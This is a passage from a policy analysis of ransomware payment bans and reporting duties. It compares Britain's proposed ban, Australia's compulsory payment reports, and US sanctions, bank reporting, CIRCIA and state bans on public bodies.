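The victim could tell the gang that the ban covers it. But any company could make the same claim to get out of paying, and the gang has no public list to check it against. It would probably treat the claim as a bargaining tactic and keep up the pressure. The stolen files might include the government's letter telling the company that it is on the list, and gangs already use AI models to read what they steal, so they could find the letter quickly. But by then they would have broken in and copied the files, and perhaps locked the machines, so the ban might save the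 company the ransom but would not have prevented the attack.

The secrecy also makes the ban harder to enforce through intermediaries. A negotiator whose client wants to pay cannot check whether the client is on the list, and without the approval step the client has no official document to show. Letting banks and negotiators check names confidentially would solve much of the problem, though each extra firm with access would make a leak more likely.

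Martin asked a government spokesperson how the ban could put off criminals who don't know whom it covers, and got no answer.

### Doubts about deterrence

People who deal with ransomware professionally had raised this problem early, at a half-day workshop on the proposals that RUSI held on 25 February 2025, in the middle of the consultation. MacColl, Mott and Ellis (2025), in *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy*, describe the 38 participants as mostly senior people from industry, including heads of information security at infrastructure companies, lawyers, incident responders and cyber insurers. Regulators, civil society, the government and the police were also represented. Some participants, who saw most gangs as opportunists, thought the ban would probably reduce payments but was unlikely to reduce attacks by much.

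Some of these participants earn money from ransomware cases, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. But they see how gangs choose victims and negotiate with them, which most respondents to the consultation do not. Their doubts also fit the British record, in which public bodies that don't pay have continued to suffer attacks. On deterrence, I give their view more weight than that of the 60 per cent of consultation respondents who expected the ban to work.

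MacColl has since gone further, telling The Times in July 2025 that it "would probably take a full payment ban" to make criminals take notice, as quoted in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025). According to Eastern Eye, Jen Ellis, who co-wrote the workshop report, told the BBC after the December 2026 announcement that she was "somewhat cynical" that a ban would stop the attacks, and that it would need to be much broader to do so. She expected it to encourage organisations to prepare better, but warned that infrastructure operators could still be hit as collateral victims of attacks on other companies.

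The government has not answered these doubts in detail. Jarvis says the ban will force criminals to "think twice" before attacking critical services, and the Cabinet Office argues gangs will not bother with attacks that earn nothing. The workshop questioned this theory, and the government has offered no new evidence for it. The Cabinet Office also cites an estimate that cyber attacks cost British organisations almost £15 billion a year, but this covers every kind of cyber attack and doesn't measure how much of the damage a ransom ban would prevent.

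The government's strongest reply is that other countries may follow. A ban covering several large economies would affect far more of the gangs' income than a British one, and Jarvis's talks with allies suggest that ministers have this in mind. So far he has named no country that has agreed to join.

### What the reporting duty will miss

Official data could eventually show whether the ban deters attacks or only shifts them to other targets, but Jarvis told Parliament that the government still lacks a comprehensive picture of ransomware in Britain. Just over 300 businesses voluntarily reported attacks in the past year.

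Under the new duty, medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a further report at 28 days. They will also have to tell the authorities if they pay. In the consultation, 75 per cent of respondents thought 72 hours reasonable for a first report. Most of those who disagreed wanted more time, with some suggesting five to seven days, and a few said that victims need to contain the attack first. A two-stage report seems a sensible compromise, since many victims will not know in the first three days how the intruders got in or what they took.

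The duty is narrower than most respondents wanted. Compulsory reporting by all organisations and individuals had the support of 63 per cent, while 41 per cent supported continuing with voluntary reports. The argument for leaving out small firms is that they have few staff to spare during a crisis. Several respondents thought it unrealistic to expect individuals to comply. The government has not yet said publicly how large an organisation must be to count as "medium". Respondents' preferred measure was annual turnover, followed by sector.

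Small companies will be free to pay ransoms and will not have to report attacks or payments. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that gangs were likely to turn to organisations outside the ban. If they move to small companies, official figures could show attacks falling. The government will be able to test Neilson's prediction among medium and large companies, but it will still depend on voluntary reports from small ones.

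If reporting and the ban begin on the same day, officials will have no reliable earlier figures to compare with later ones. If reporting began a year before the ban, they could see how often gangs attacked organisations the ban would cover and those it would not, and whether that changed once it took effect. Ministers have not set a date for either measure, so they could still do this.

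## Compulsory payment reports in Australia

Australian ministers raised the idea of banning ransom payments more than two years before Britain opened its consultation, then put it aside. Since 30 May 2025, Australia has instead required businesses above a certain size to tell the government when they pay a ransom. The rule does not stop anyone from paying, so its value depends on what the government learns from the reports and how it uses that information.

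### Why ministers put off a ban

In September 2022 an attacker stole customer records from Optus, one of Australia's largest telecoms companies, demanded A$1.5 million and then withdrew the demand. Attackers next stole the records of 9.7 million customers from Medibank, a health insurer, and reportedly demanded A$15 million, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory Ransomware Payment Reporting* (2024). Medibank refused to pay, and the criminals published health claims data on about 480,000 people, including details of abortions and treatment for drug addiction, according to The Record's *Australia drops plans to ban ransomware payments in new national cyber strategy*.

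That November, Clare O'Neil, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said on television that the government would consider making ransom payments illegal, according to TRT World's *Australia mulling ban on paying ransom to hackers*. A 2023 consultation asked whether a ban should apply to victims, insurers or both. Respondents pointed out that paying could be cheaper than recovering by other means.

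In November 2023 O'Neil shelved the ban for at least two years. She said the federal police were not properly resourced to deal with ransomware and companies under attack had no proper system of support, according to iTnews' *Gov shelves ransomware payments ban for at least two years*. She still called a ban "inevitable" and told journalists that she would have preferred one, The Record reported. Dey and Lahiri's model supports her objection to the timing, because a ban does less harm once help with recovery has made refusing to pay cheaper.

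The two years ended in late 2025. Tony Burke, now the cyber security minister, announced the next stage of the national strategy on 11 June 2026, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2* (2026). The key actions in the department's *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026) include an international framework of ransomware standards, but not a ban. The government does not appear to have explained how it settled the question O'Neil promised to revisit.

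### Why the duty covers only payments

Officials considered four alternatives to a ban: leaving things alone, encouraging voluntary reports, requiring reports of payments, or requiring reports of both demands and payments. The Department of Home Affairs rejected the first two because businesses had made too little use of the existing voluntary channels. It cited research by the Australian Institute of Criminology in which only one in five ransomware victims sought help from the police or the government's cyber security centre.

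The department thought that reporting every demand would burden businesses more than the extra benefit justified. Many of the businesses and other bodies it consulted agreed, but a 2023 survey by the advisory firm McGrathNicol suggests that others would have accepted more reporting. Of 500 Australian businesses, 60 per cent thought that reporting ransomware attacks should be compulsory, and 32 per cent wanted to limit the duty to cases where the victim paid.

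Because the duty to report covers only victims who pay, officials can't calculate what share of all victims pay. If reported payments fell, officials couldn't tell from the reports whether gangs had attacked less often or victims had refused more often.

### What a business has to do

The duty applies to businesses operating in Australia that had a turnover of at least A$3 million in the previous financial year, and to organisations responsible for certain critical infrastructure, whatever their turnover. Federal and state government bodies do not count as businesses under the turnover test. The Minister for Home Affairs' *Explanatory Statement, Cyber Security (Ransomware Payment Reporting) Rules 2025* (2025) estimates that the threshold covers 6.56 per cent of registered businesses, which account for about half of all business turnover. The other threshold that officials considered, A$10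 million, would have covered less than a third as many businesses.

The turnover threshold is lower for a business that traded for only part of the year. The Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting is active from 30 May* gives the example of a biotechnology start-up that opened 73 days before the end of the financial year. Its threshold is 73/365 of A$3 million, or A$600,000, so its turnover of A$1.2 million makes it subject to the reporting duty.

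A covered business must report if a cyber incident has affected it, directly or indirectly, and it has paid the extortionist or knows that someone else has paid on its behalf. Gifts, services and other benefits count as payment. A business that refuses a demand does not have to report it.

The Department of Home Affairs illustrates the rule with two cases involving a foreign software supplier. In the first, criminals break into the supplier and lock out its Australian customer, which must report because it hires a foreign negotiator to pay in bitcoin. In the second, the supplier pays US$5,000 to unlock 20 of its own files, and an Australian customer that suffered no effects and didn't know about the payment doesn't have to report. The rule seems to miss cases where the attack disrupts the customer but the foreign supplier pays only on its own behalf. The customer hasn't paid, nobody has paid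 for it, and the rule doesn't cover the supplier.

The business has 72 hours to report, starting when it pays or when it learns that someone has paid on its behalf. The coming British duty will start the clock earlier, when the victim discovers the attack. The report goes through a form on the website of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence agency, and must cover the following:

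| What the business reports | What the government wants it for |
| --- | --- |
| When the attack happened, when the business noticed, and the effect on it and its customers | Learning which sectors gangs attack and how much harm they do |
| The type of malware | Learning which gangs are most active and successful |
| The weakness that the attackers exploited | Advising other businesses on what to fix |
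| The sum or benefit demanded, the sum or benefit given, and the method | Learning how much reaches criminals and by what route |
| The timing and a short description of any messages and negotiations | Learning how gangs treat their victims |

A business has to supply only what it knows or can find out by reasonable enquiry within the 72 hours. It may select "Unknown" for the malware and the exploited weakness, according to a Department of Home Affairs guide to the form. The victim can therefore comply without knowing who attacked it, an advantage over sanctions law. But the Minister for Home Affairs says only that a report "can" include the address of the crypto wallet that received the payment, which is the most useful detail for tracing the money.

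A business that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to 60 penalty units, the standard unit for fines in Australian federal law. That came to A$19,800 in early 2026, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). McGrathNicol estimated that the average Australian ransom payment in 2025 was A$711,000, so the maximum fine is less than 3 per cent of that average. If the authorities discovered one unreported payment in four, the expected fine would be at most A$4,950.

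But a report also costs little to make. The government estimates the initial cost of complying at A$276.80 for a business with a turnover of A$3 million. The larger risk is that officials, regulators or customers will use the report against the business, which the law tries to prevent by limiting what anyone can do with the report.

### Limits on using the reports

Officials may use a report to help the victim, coordinate the government's response, brief ministers and carry out the work of an intelligence agency. They may also use it to enforce the reporting duty itself and to prosecute people who lie in a report or obstruct officials. According to the Department of Home Affairs, they may not use it to investigate or penalise a victim's breaches of other laws. The same limits apply when one agency passes the information to another. In the department's example, a report goes to the National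 Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major attacks, and then to an intelligence agency, and neither may use it for enforcement.

Courts and tribunals generally can't admit a report as evidence against the business that made it. Exceptions include royal commissions, coroners' inquests and proceedings under the reporting law itself. Reporting also doesn't affect a claim to legal professional privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential.

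If a retailer reports that intruders used a flaw it had known about for months and never fixed, customers suing over their stolen data couldn't rely on that report. Prosecutors also couldn't put the report before a court if the retailer had unknowingly paid someone on Australia's sanctions list, such as Dmitry Khoroshev, who was added in 2024 for his role in leading LockBit. This protection is narrower than the phrase "no-fault, no-liability" in the 2023 strategy suggests. Reporting a payment doesn't make it lawful, and the protection doesn't cover what regulators can establish by other means.

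The protection is also weakest for a business that reports late. Officials may use a report to enforce the 72-hour deadline, so a company that reports a month after paying gives them evidence of its own breach. In principle, such a company may be safer staying silent, particularly if nobody else knows about the payment.

Evidence that such limits make victims more open comes from a separate rule on information that organisations give voluntarily. Since November 2024 neither ASD nor the coordinator has been allowed to use that information for regulatory purposes. The Department of Home Affairs' *2025 Review* (2026) describes an organisation that was reluctant to discuss an attack until it learned of this limit, and then shared details of the stolen data and the attackers. The share of organisations that responded when ASD contacted them about suspicious activity rose from 53 per cent in the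 second half of 2024 to 67 per cent in the first half of 2025, though the department acknowledges that several factors probably contributed. The figures also concern organisations that ASD contacted, whereas a business that has quietly paid a ransom has to report it without being contacted first.

Even so, it is much easier to ask payers to be open when the payment is legal. Under a ban, anyone who reported a payment would be admitting to breaking the law. The law could protect payers who report, but that would weaken the ban.

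### The first 94 payments

Secolve, a Sydney security company, obtained most of the first results through a freedom of information request in November 2025 and gave them to iTnews, which then got newer figures from Home Affairs. The government did not publish the results on its own initiative. In the eight months to January 2026, 75 businesses above the turnover threshold reported paying, between seven and 13 a month. Organisations responsible for critical infrastructure made another 19 reports, for a total of 94.

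Little is known about the payers beyond these two categories. The figures do not separate companies with a turnover of A$3 million, which is not especially large, from the country's biggest, so they do not show whether the payers were the "big end of town" that the iTnews headline refers to. The amounts are also secret. A Home Affairs spokesperson told iTnews that the law protects information on individual payments. That would not obviously prevent the department from publishing a total or median for all 94, which would identify nobody.

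Critical infrastructure accounts for about a fifth of the reports. A targeted ban on British lines would therefore have applied to perhaps 19 of the 94 payments, and the other 75 businesses could still have paid. This estimate is rough because Australia and Britain define critical infrastructure differently.

The reports also suggest that other sources had missed many victims. ASD responded to 138 ransomware incidents in the 2024–25 financial year. Reported payments are now running at about 141 a year, which excludes victims who refused to pay. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026) gives S-RM's count of publicly disclosed Australian victims in 2025 as 130, or about 87 over eight months, which is fewer than the number of reported payers. This is probably because gangs use their leak sites to press victims who haven't paid, so many of those who pay quickly never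 appear there.

Surveys suggest far more payments than the 94 reports from the whole country, even allowing for the longer periods the surveys cover. Of 280 Australian businesses that told McGrathNicol in 2023 that ransomware had hit them in the past five years, 75 per cent, or 210, said they had paid. In 2026 Veeam found that 52 per cent of Australian organisations in its survey had met a criminal's demands, against 40 per cent worldwide, according to FBC News' *More Australian firms are panicking and paying ransoms* (2026). Veeam sells backup software and gains from alarming figures, and people who have dealt with an attack may be more willing to answer a survey about ransomware. The surveys probably overstate how common payment is, but the reports may still be far from complete.

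### Slow enforcement and little publication

For the first seven months, the Department of Home Affairs focused on explaining the duty to report and planned to act only against egregious failures to do so. It said a second phase, combining education with enforcement, would begin in January 2026. The law allows the department to investigate businesses, issue infringement notices, seek injunctions and impose civil penalties.

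The change seems to have been slight in practice. The Department of Home Affairs wrote in its review that during 2026 it was still looking at how to make reporting easier and would "consider when it would be appropriate" to enforce more actively. It does not appear to have announced a penalty against any business. The department also told iTnews that it expected more reports as businesses became familiar with the duty, so it presumably thinks some don't report because they don't know about it. A rise in reports over the next year or two therefore wouldn't show that more businesses were paying.

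Australian government agencies set a discouraging precedent for compulsory reporting. They must report significant cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), but only 35 per cent of federal bodies reported at least half of the incidents they observed in 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. Many of the unreported incidents may have been too minor to require a report.

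The main public criticism of the scheme is that the government doesn't publish what it learns. On the day the duty began, The Strategist's *Mandatory ransomware reporting* (2025) pointed out that the law doesn't require officials to publish anything. It argued for regular anonymised figures, so that security companies and researchers could see which sectors gangs attack, which weaknesses they exploit and why businesses keep paying. ASD's existing figures are a poor guide because government agencies file the largest number of incident reports. The 2023 strategy had suggested that the government could share anonymised trends.

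Later evidence has supported the criticism. In its 2026 review, the department cited McGrathNicol's survey for the average ransom, although businesses had been reporting the actual amounts to it for months. In October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* gave totals for cybercrime reports, incidents and warnings, but no count of ransom payments.

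Martin (2026) reports in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that ASD alerted organisations to possible attacks more than 4,400 times in the year to June 2026, and that its tip-offs helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. Payment reports may have contributed to some of these warnings, but ASD has not said so. The warnings also don't help insurers or company boards judge how often businesses like theirs pay ransoms.

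### Payments the reports miss

A report filed up to three days after a payment can't stop it, whereas Britain's abandoned approval step would at least have alerted officials beforehand. Australian officials hear about many attacks only after the victim has paid, when advice on recovering without paying comes too late.

The reports could still reduce criminals' income later. The Minister for Home Affairs expects them to support police investigations and offensive cyber operations against gangs. In the international operation against LockBit, police froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, and wallet addresses from victims could help them find more such accounts. Nobody has yet published a case in which an Australian payment report led to a seizure or an arrest, though such a case might not become public because the reports are secret.

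Having to report a payment to the government might also make some company boards reconsider paying. The monthly figures aren't enough to confirm this, because Australia had no comparable count before May 2025.

Some payments are missing because the law doesn't require businesses below the turnover threshold to report them. More than 93 per cent of registered businesses fall below it, and the department's review describes small and medium-sized companies as the most frequent targets. Other payments are missing because a recovery firm paid without telling the victim, as Proven Data Recovery did, or because the victim decided to hide the payment. The total of 94 is therefore a minimum, and the reports alone can't show how many payments are missing.

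Estimating the true number would take a second, independent list of payers, which police sometimes obtain when they seize a gang's records. If such records named 20 Australian businesses that had paid and were under the duty to report, and eight had reported, the reporting rate would be 40 per cent and the 94 reports would imply about 235 payments. This method assumes that one gang's victims are as likely to report as other victims, which may not hold if some gangs mainly attack companies with more to hide. The permitted uses of the reports should allow the check, since they include enforcing the reporting duty.

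According to the Department of Home Affairs, the FBI estimated that only 20 per cent of the victims of the ransomware gang Hive reported the attack to the authorities in 2022. If Australian payers reported at the same rate, 94 reports would represent 470 payments. A legal duty to report ought to produce a higher rate, but the government has published nothing that shows whether it has.

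## Why the United States has no federal ban

The United States has no general federal ban on ransom payments. Private companies were generally free to pay as of July 2024 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2024), and Congress does not appear to have changed that since. The federal rule closest to completion in late 2026 would require some companies to report their ransom payments, which implies that they can legally make them. Sanctions prohibit payments to particular criminals, banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and a few states ban their own public bodies from paying.

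### The debate after Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, to shut down its pipeline. Drivers queued at petrol stations and some pumps ran dry. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million, according to Government Technology. The FBI traced the payment, and a month later the Justice Department seized 63.7 of the roughly 75 bitcoin. The seized bitcoin was worth only about $2.3 million by then, mainly because the price had fallen.

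Some officials wanted to outlaw ransom payments. Jennifer Granholm, then the energy secretary, said in a television interview in June 2021 that she would support a ban, because paying encourages the criminals. The FBI opposed a ban. Bryan Vorndran, who led its cyber division, told a Senate committee that July that a ban would give gangs a second way to blackmail victims, because a company that paid illegally would have to hide the payment and the gang could threaten to reveal it.

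Colonial's experience gives the FBI's argument some support. The company told the FBI about the attack early, which helped investigators recover about 85 per cent of the bitcoin, and it might have kept quiet if paying had been illegal. But if a ban had persuaded Colonial not to pay, the criminals would have received nothing, whereas they kept about 15 per cent even though the recovery was unusually successful.

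The Ransomware Task Force had published its recommendations shortly before the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had convened this group of companies, officials and researchers. The task force wanted to discourage payments as far as possible but could not agree on whether to prohibit them, StateScoop reported. Its main worry was that gangs would test a ban to see whether the government would give way. Because attacks cost little and carry little risk, gangs would probably continue them for a while and concentrate on hospitals, local governments and other essential organisations.

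This worry led the task force to set conditions for a ban. It thought many organisations were too poorly protected to survive refusing to pay, so governments should first strengthen these organisations' defences and help victims with the cost of recovery, then phase in a ban. In April 2024, its leaders listed steps for governments to prepare organisations, deter attackers, disrupt their operations and help victims respond. They advised against a ban until governments had made more progress on these steps.

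Conditions like these could postpone a ban indefinitely, since some organisations will always have poor backups. Dey and Lahiri's model suggests a narrower test of whether, for most victims a ban would bind, refusing to pay has become only slightly more expensive than paying. Nobody appears to have measured this for American organisations.

The White House came closest to a ban in 2023. In May of that year Anne Neuberger, then its senior cyber security official, said the administration was considering a ban with a waiver, under which a victim could notify the government and ask permission to pay. Britain proposed a similar approval step in 2025 and later dropped it. The US administration did not go ahead with its ban, and in 2024 Jen Easterly, who ran the federal cyber defence agency, said that for practical reasons she did not expect one in the United States.

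Congress has considered narrower measures. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN analysis shows scope of ransomware problem* (2025) mentions a proposed bill to block large ransom payments by financial institutions. A version that Patrick McHenry, a Republican congressman, introduced in 2021 would have set the limit at $100,000, with exceptions for payments authorised by law enforcement or the president. The proposed Ransom Disclosure Act, which McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware* discusses, would have required victims to report a payment within 48 hours. Neither became law, and in 2022 Congress instead passed a reporting requirement for critical infrastructure.

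### Sanctions as a partial ban

Sanctions come closest to a federal ban. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces them, published its *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* in September 2021. The advisory explains how existing law applies to ransoms and has no legal force of its own. Americans may not deal, directly or indirectly, with people on OFAC's list or with places under a general embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. This applies to victims that pay and to the banks, insurers and response firms that help them.

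Under strict liability, even a careful payer can break the law. For example, a manufacturer might pay a previously unknown gang, and investigators might discover a year later that a criminal on the sanctions list was running it under a new name. The payment would be illegal, even though checking the list could not have revealed the connection.

The list also lags well behind the crimes. The dates in the advisory show how far:

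| Malware | When the attacks began | Whom OFAC listed, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptolocker | 2013 | Its developer, December 2016 |
| SamSam | Late 2015 | Two Iranians who gave material support, November 2018 |
| WannaCry 2.0 | May 2017 | North Korea's Lazarus Group, September 2019 |
| Dridex, which stole bank logins | 2015 | Evil Corp and its leader, December 2019 |

SamSam ransomware hit Atlanta in March 2018. If the city had paid the $51,000 ransom, it might have unknowingly broken the embargo on Iran, even though OFAC didn't list anyone connected with the attacks until eight months later.

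If a company reports an attack to law enforcement or another relevant agency on its own initiative and as soon as possible after discovering it, OFAC treats the report as voluntary disclosure of any sanctions breach that follows. Under OFAC's general guidelines, this roughly halves the starting amount of a fine. OFAC also gives significant credit for continued cooperation, such as handing over the ransom demand and payment instructions, and for earlier precautions such as offline backups and staff training. A company that has done these things is more likely to receive a private letter than a public penalty.

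OFAC's lenience toward victims that report is weaker protection than Australia's limits on using payment reports, because OFAC only says how it is likely to use its discretion. A victim gets full credit only if it reports before deciding whether to pay, and the FBI may then tell it that the attacker is on the sanctions list. Paying after that would be a knowing violation, which prosecutors can treat as a crime. A victim that would rather not find out therefore has a reason to delay its report, although it would then receive less lenience.

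A victim can also apply to OFAC for a licence to pay a listed criminal, but OFAC reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. In practice, licensing mainly lets the government allow a payment in an emergency.

OFAC does not appear to have publicly fined any victim for paying a ransom. The law firm Alston & Bird concluded from the advisory that its real targets were cryptocurrency exchanges. In the same month, OFAC sanctioned SUEX, the first exchange it had listed over ransomware. SUEX had handled the proceeds of at least eight types of ransomware, and more than 40 per cent of its known transactions involved illicit actors. Sanctioning an exchange makes more sense than fining a hospital, because it affects every gang that used the exchange without punishing a victim.

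For victims, the sanctions are therefore a ban with an uncertain scope and little visible enforcement. They probably stop some payments to well-known groups, because banks and negotiators check names before sending money. They can do little about a gang that is new or unidentified.

### What American banks report

The Treasury already receives reports of ransom payments from financial firms rather than victims. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks, crypto exchanges and other financial firms to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. A bank might file a report when a client with no history of cryptocurrency transactions has a computer outage and wires $150,000 to an exchange the next day.

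FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) is its latest count. It drew on 7,395 reports, which covered 4,194 incidents:

| Year of the attack | Incidents | Payments | Median payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1,206 | About $620 million | $124,097 |
| 2023 | 1,512 | About $1.1 billion | $175,000 |
| 2024 | 1,476 | About $734 million | $155,257 |

The 2022 payment total is calculated from FinCEN's statement that payments rose 77 per cent in 2023. FinCEN puts the three-year total at more than $2.1 billion, but the yearly figures add up to about $2.45 billion. FinCEN does not explain the difference.

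FinCEN links the fall in 2024 to police action against two large gangs, ALPHV in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. This is plausible, since the two had collected about $395 million and $252 million over the three years. The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because FinCEN counted only reports received by 1 February 2025, which left banks little time to report attacks from the last weeks of 2024.

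The totals overcount in some ways and undercount in others. They include some payments that victims attempted but never completed, and a single report can mix ransoms with other transactions. They also omit any ransom that a bank did not recognise as one, or that passed through a firm outside the American rules. FinCEN's figure for 2024 is about four fifths of the $892 million that Chainalysis now estimates worldwide. American victims do pay a large share of the world's ransoms, but a figure that high suggests that FinCEN's total is somewhat inflated or that Chainalysis's is too low.

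Financial firms paid the most of any industry, about $366 million over the three years, followed by healthcare with $305 million and manufacturing with $285 million. Financial firms also file the reports, so they may be better at recording attacks on themselves. Government was not among the five industries with the most incidents or the largest payments, which limits how much a ban on payments by public bodies could reduce the gangs' income.

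The data also show why strict liability worries payers. The name of the ransomware is often the victim's best clue to who is demanding the money, but FinCEN identified 267 versions in three years, and 429 reports did not name the version.

### A reporting law without a rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, known as CIRCIA, in March 2022. It was meant to replace voluntary reporting with a legal duty, but companies will not have to report anything under it until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal cyber defence agency, issues a final rule. CISA has repeatedly missed its dates:

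| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March 2022 | CIRCIA became law |
| April 2024 | CISA published a proposed rule |
| October 2025 | CISA missed the legal deadline for the final rule |
| May 2026 | CISA missed its new target |
| September 2026 | CISA missed its next target |
| 1 October 2026 | CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review |

The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and had apparently not been published by early December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected effective date, nearly five years after the act. CISA has not released the final text, which may differ from the 2024 proposal in what it requires.

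Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, a company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The payment report would be due even if the attack was too small to report, as Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) explains. For example, a food wholesaler that lost one ordering system for a few hours might have no incident to report, but if it paid $20,000 for the decryption key, it would have a day to report the payment to CISA.

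The proposal defines critical infrastructure broadly. Its 16 sectors include commercial services, food and agriculture, and information technology as well as power and transport, and most American companies operate in at least one, according to National Law Review. The proposal would exempt most small businesses, but CISA estimates that it would still cover about 316,000 organisations, far more than any British list of critical operators is likely to contain.

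A company that did not report would not face an automatic fine. CISA would first have to suspect a failure to report. The act would then let it ask the company for information and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court.

Industry objected to the number of organisations covered, the short deadlines, the record-keeping and the cost, according to Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. It objected most consistently to duplication. A bank that suffers a serious attack may already have to notify its regulator within 36 hours and, if its shares are publicly traded, tell investors within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to them. CIRCIA would add a third report with its own deadline and form. The proposal would excuse a company that had already reported to another federal agency, but only if that agency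 had an agreement with CISA to share the information.

CISA acknowledged that many comments asked for lighter duties, clearer definitions and better alignment with other rules. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Objections only partly explain the delay. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also mentions scheduling problems caused by a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

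The objections apply much more strongly to incident reports than to payment reports. Banks reported 1,476 ransomware incidents in 2024. Even if every one had involved a payment by one of the 316,000 organisations under the proposed rule, fewer than one in 200 of those organisations would have had to file a payment report that year. But the same rule covers both kinds of report, so payment reporting has been delayed while industry and CISA argued over incident reports. Australia chose payment reports alone and already has them.

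CISA meanwhile relies mostly on voluntary reports from outside the federal government. On 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form for these reports, with standard terms for attackers' methods so that its staff can spot connections between attacks.

### State bans on public bodies

North Carolina became the first state to ban ransom payments by public bodies in late 2021. Legislators in at least three states were considering such bans by that July, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Weigh Bans on Ransomware Payoffs* (2021). Jake Johnson, who sponsored North Carolina's bill, said it was ready when the Colonial Pipeline attack made colleagues pay attention. The state House passed the bill unanimously.

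The law covers the whole public sector, including courts, schools and the state university. It also forbids these bodies from communicating with the attackers, according to Connell Foley's *Two States Now Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms*. A school district therefore can't ask the gang to unlock a sample file, or keep it talking while the district restores its backups. The district must report the attack to the state's technology department within 24 hours. The law has no exceptions, so a public hospital or emergency call centre with no usable backups would have to rebuild its systems, however long that took.

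Florida followed in 2022. Its ban covers state agencies, counties and municipalities but appears to leave out school districts and universities, according to Mondaq's *Florida Follows North Carolina In Prohibiting State Agencies From Paying Ransoms*. StateScoop reported the argument that leaving schools out was sensible because of the services they provide and the data they hold on children. That argument implies that paying sometimes protects people, which is hard to reconcile with banning payments by a county that runs an ambulance service. Florida also gives public bodies only 12 hours to report an attack and sets security standards for local governments.

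Other states have been more cautious. By mid-2024 Tennessee had restricted payments by public bodies, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. A Texas bill died in committee. In January 2022 Pennsylvania's Senate approved a ban on using taxpayers' money for ransoms, but the bill let the governor authorise a payment after declaring a disaster emergency. A New York bill would have covered private companies too. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* reported that a ban on public payments sponsored by Senator Diane Savino never reached the Senate floor.

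Ohio requires an approval step for local governments. Since 30 September 2025, a local government may pay a ransom only if its legislative body, such as a city council, passes a resolution explaining why paying is in its best interest, according to *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments* (2025). Supporters said this would protect taxpayers' money and make decisions transparent, while some local government groups objected on practical grounds and on principle. In practice, a council has to meet, debate and vote while its systems are down, and if the gang follows the debate, it may learn how badly the council needs its files.

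The state bans openly rely on pushing attacks elsewhere. According to JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard*, lawmakers in North Carolina and Pennsylvania suggested that gangs would learn which public bodies could not pay and look for victims in other states. Congress would have little reason to copy a ban that moved attacks from one state to another, unless it expected a federal ban to make gangs leave American victims alone altogether.

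### Did attacks fall?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether attacks fell in North Carolina or Florida after the bans. When Florida passed its law, CPO Magazine noted that there were very few real cases for judging whether bans reduce attacks, and the evidence has improved little since.

Comparing the number of attacks before and after a ban would be unreliable because the numbers are small. If public bodies in a state suffered ten attacks a year on average, chance alone could easily produce seven one year and thirteen the next. Both states also introduced strict reporting deadlines with their bans, so official counts could rise because more victims were reporting, even if gangs were attacking less often.

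The number of victims on the gangs' leak sites would be misleading in a different way, because gangs mostly use the sites to name victims who have refused to pay. Suppose gangs attack ten towns and three pay quickly, so seven appear on the sites. If a ban stopped every town from paying, the same ten attacks would put all ten on the sites, and the count would rise by more than 40 per cent.

A better test is possible because North Carolina's ban covers both schools and town halls, while Florida's covers only town halls. If bans deter gangs, attacks on Florida's town halls should have fallen compared with attacks on its schools, and North Carolina should show no such gap. Comparing victims within each state would remove much of the effect of national trends, such as a large gang closing down. The test would still need several years of data and equally complete counts of attacks on schools in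 both states. Florida may not have such a count if its reporting duty also leaves out schools.

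## Victims' objections and the exemptions proposed in reply

Victims' objections to a payment ban are persuasive largely because victims can often estimate their losses from refusing to pay, while nobody has shown that a ban reduces attacks. They argue that a ban could endanger lives, punish the victims of a crime, ruin small firms, push attacks onto others and lead victims to hide payments from the police. Most of these arguments assume that paying would solve the victim's problem, but it often doesn't.

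### What a payment buys

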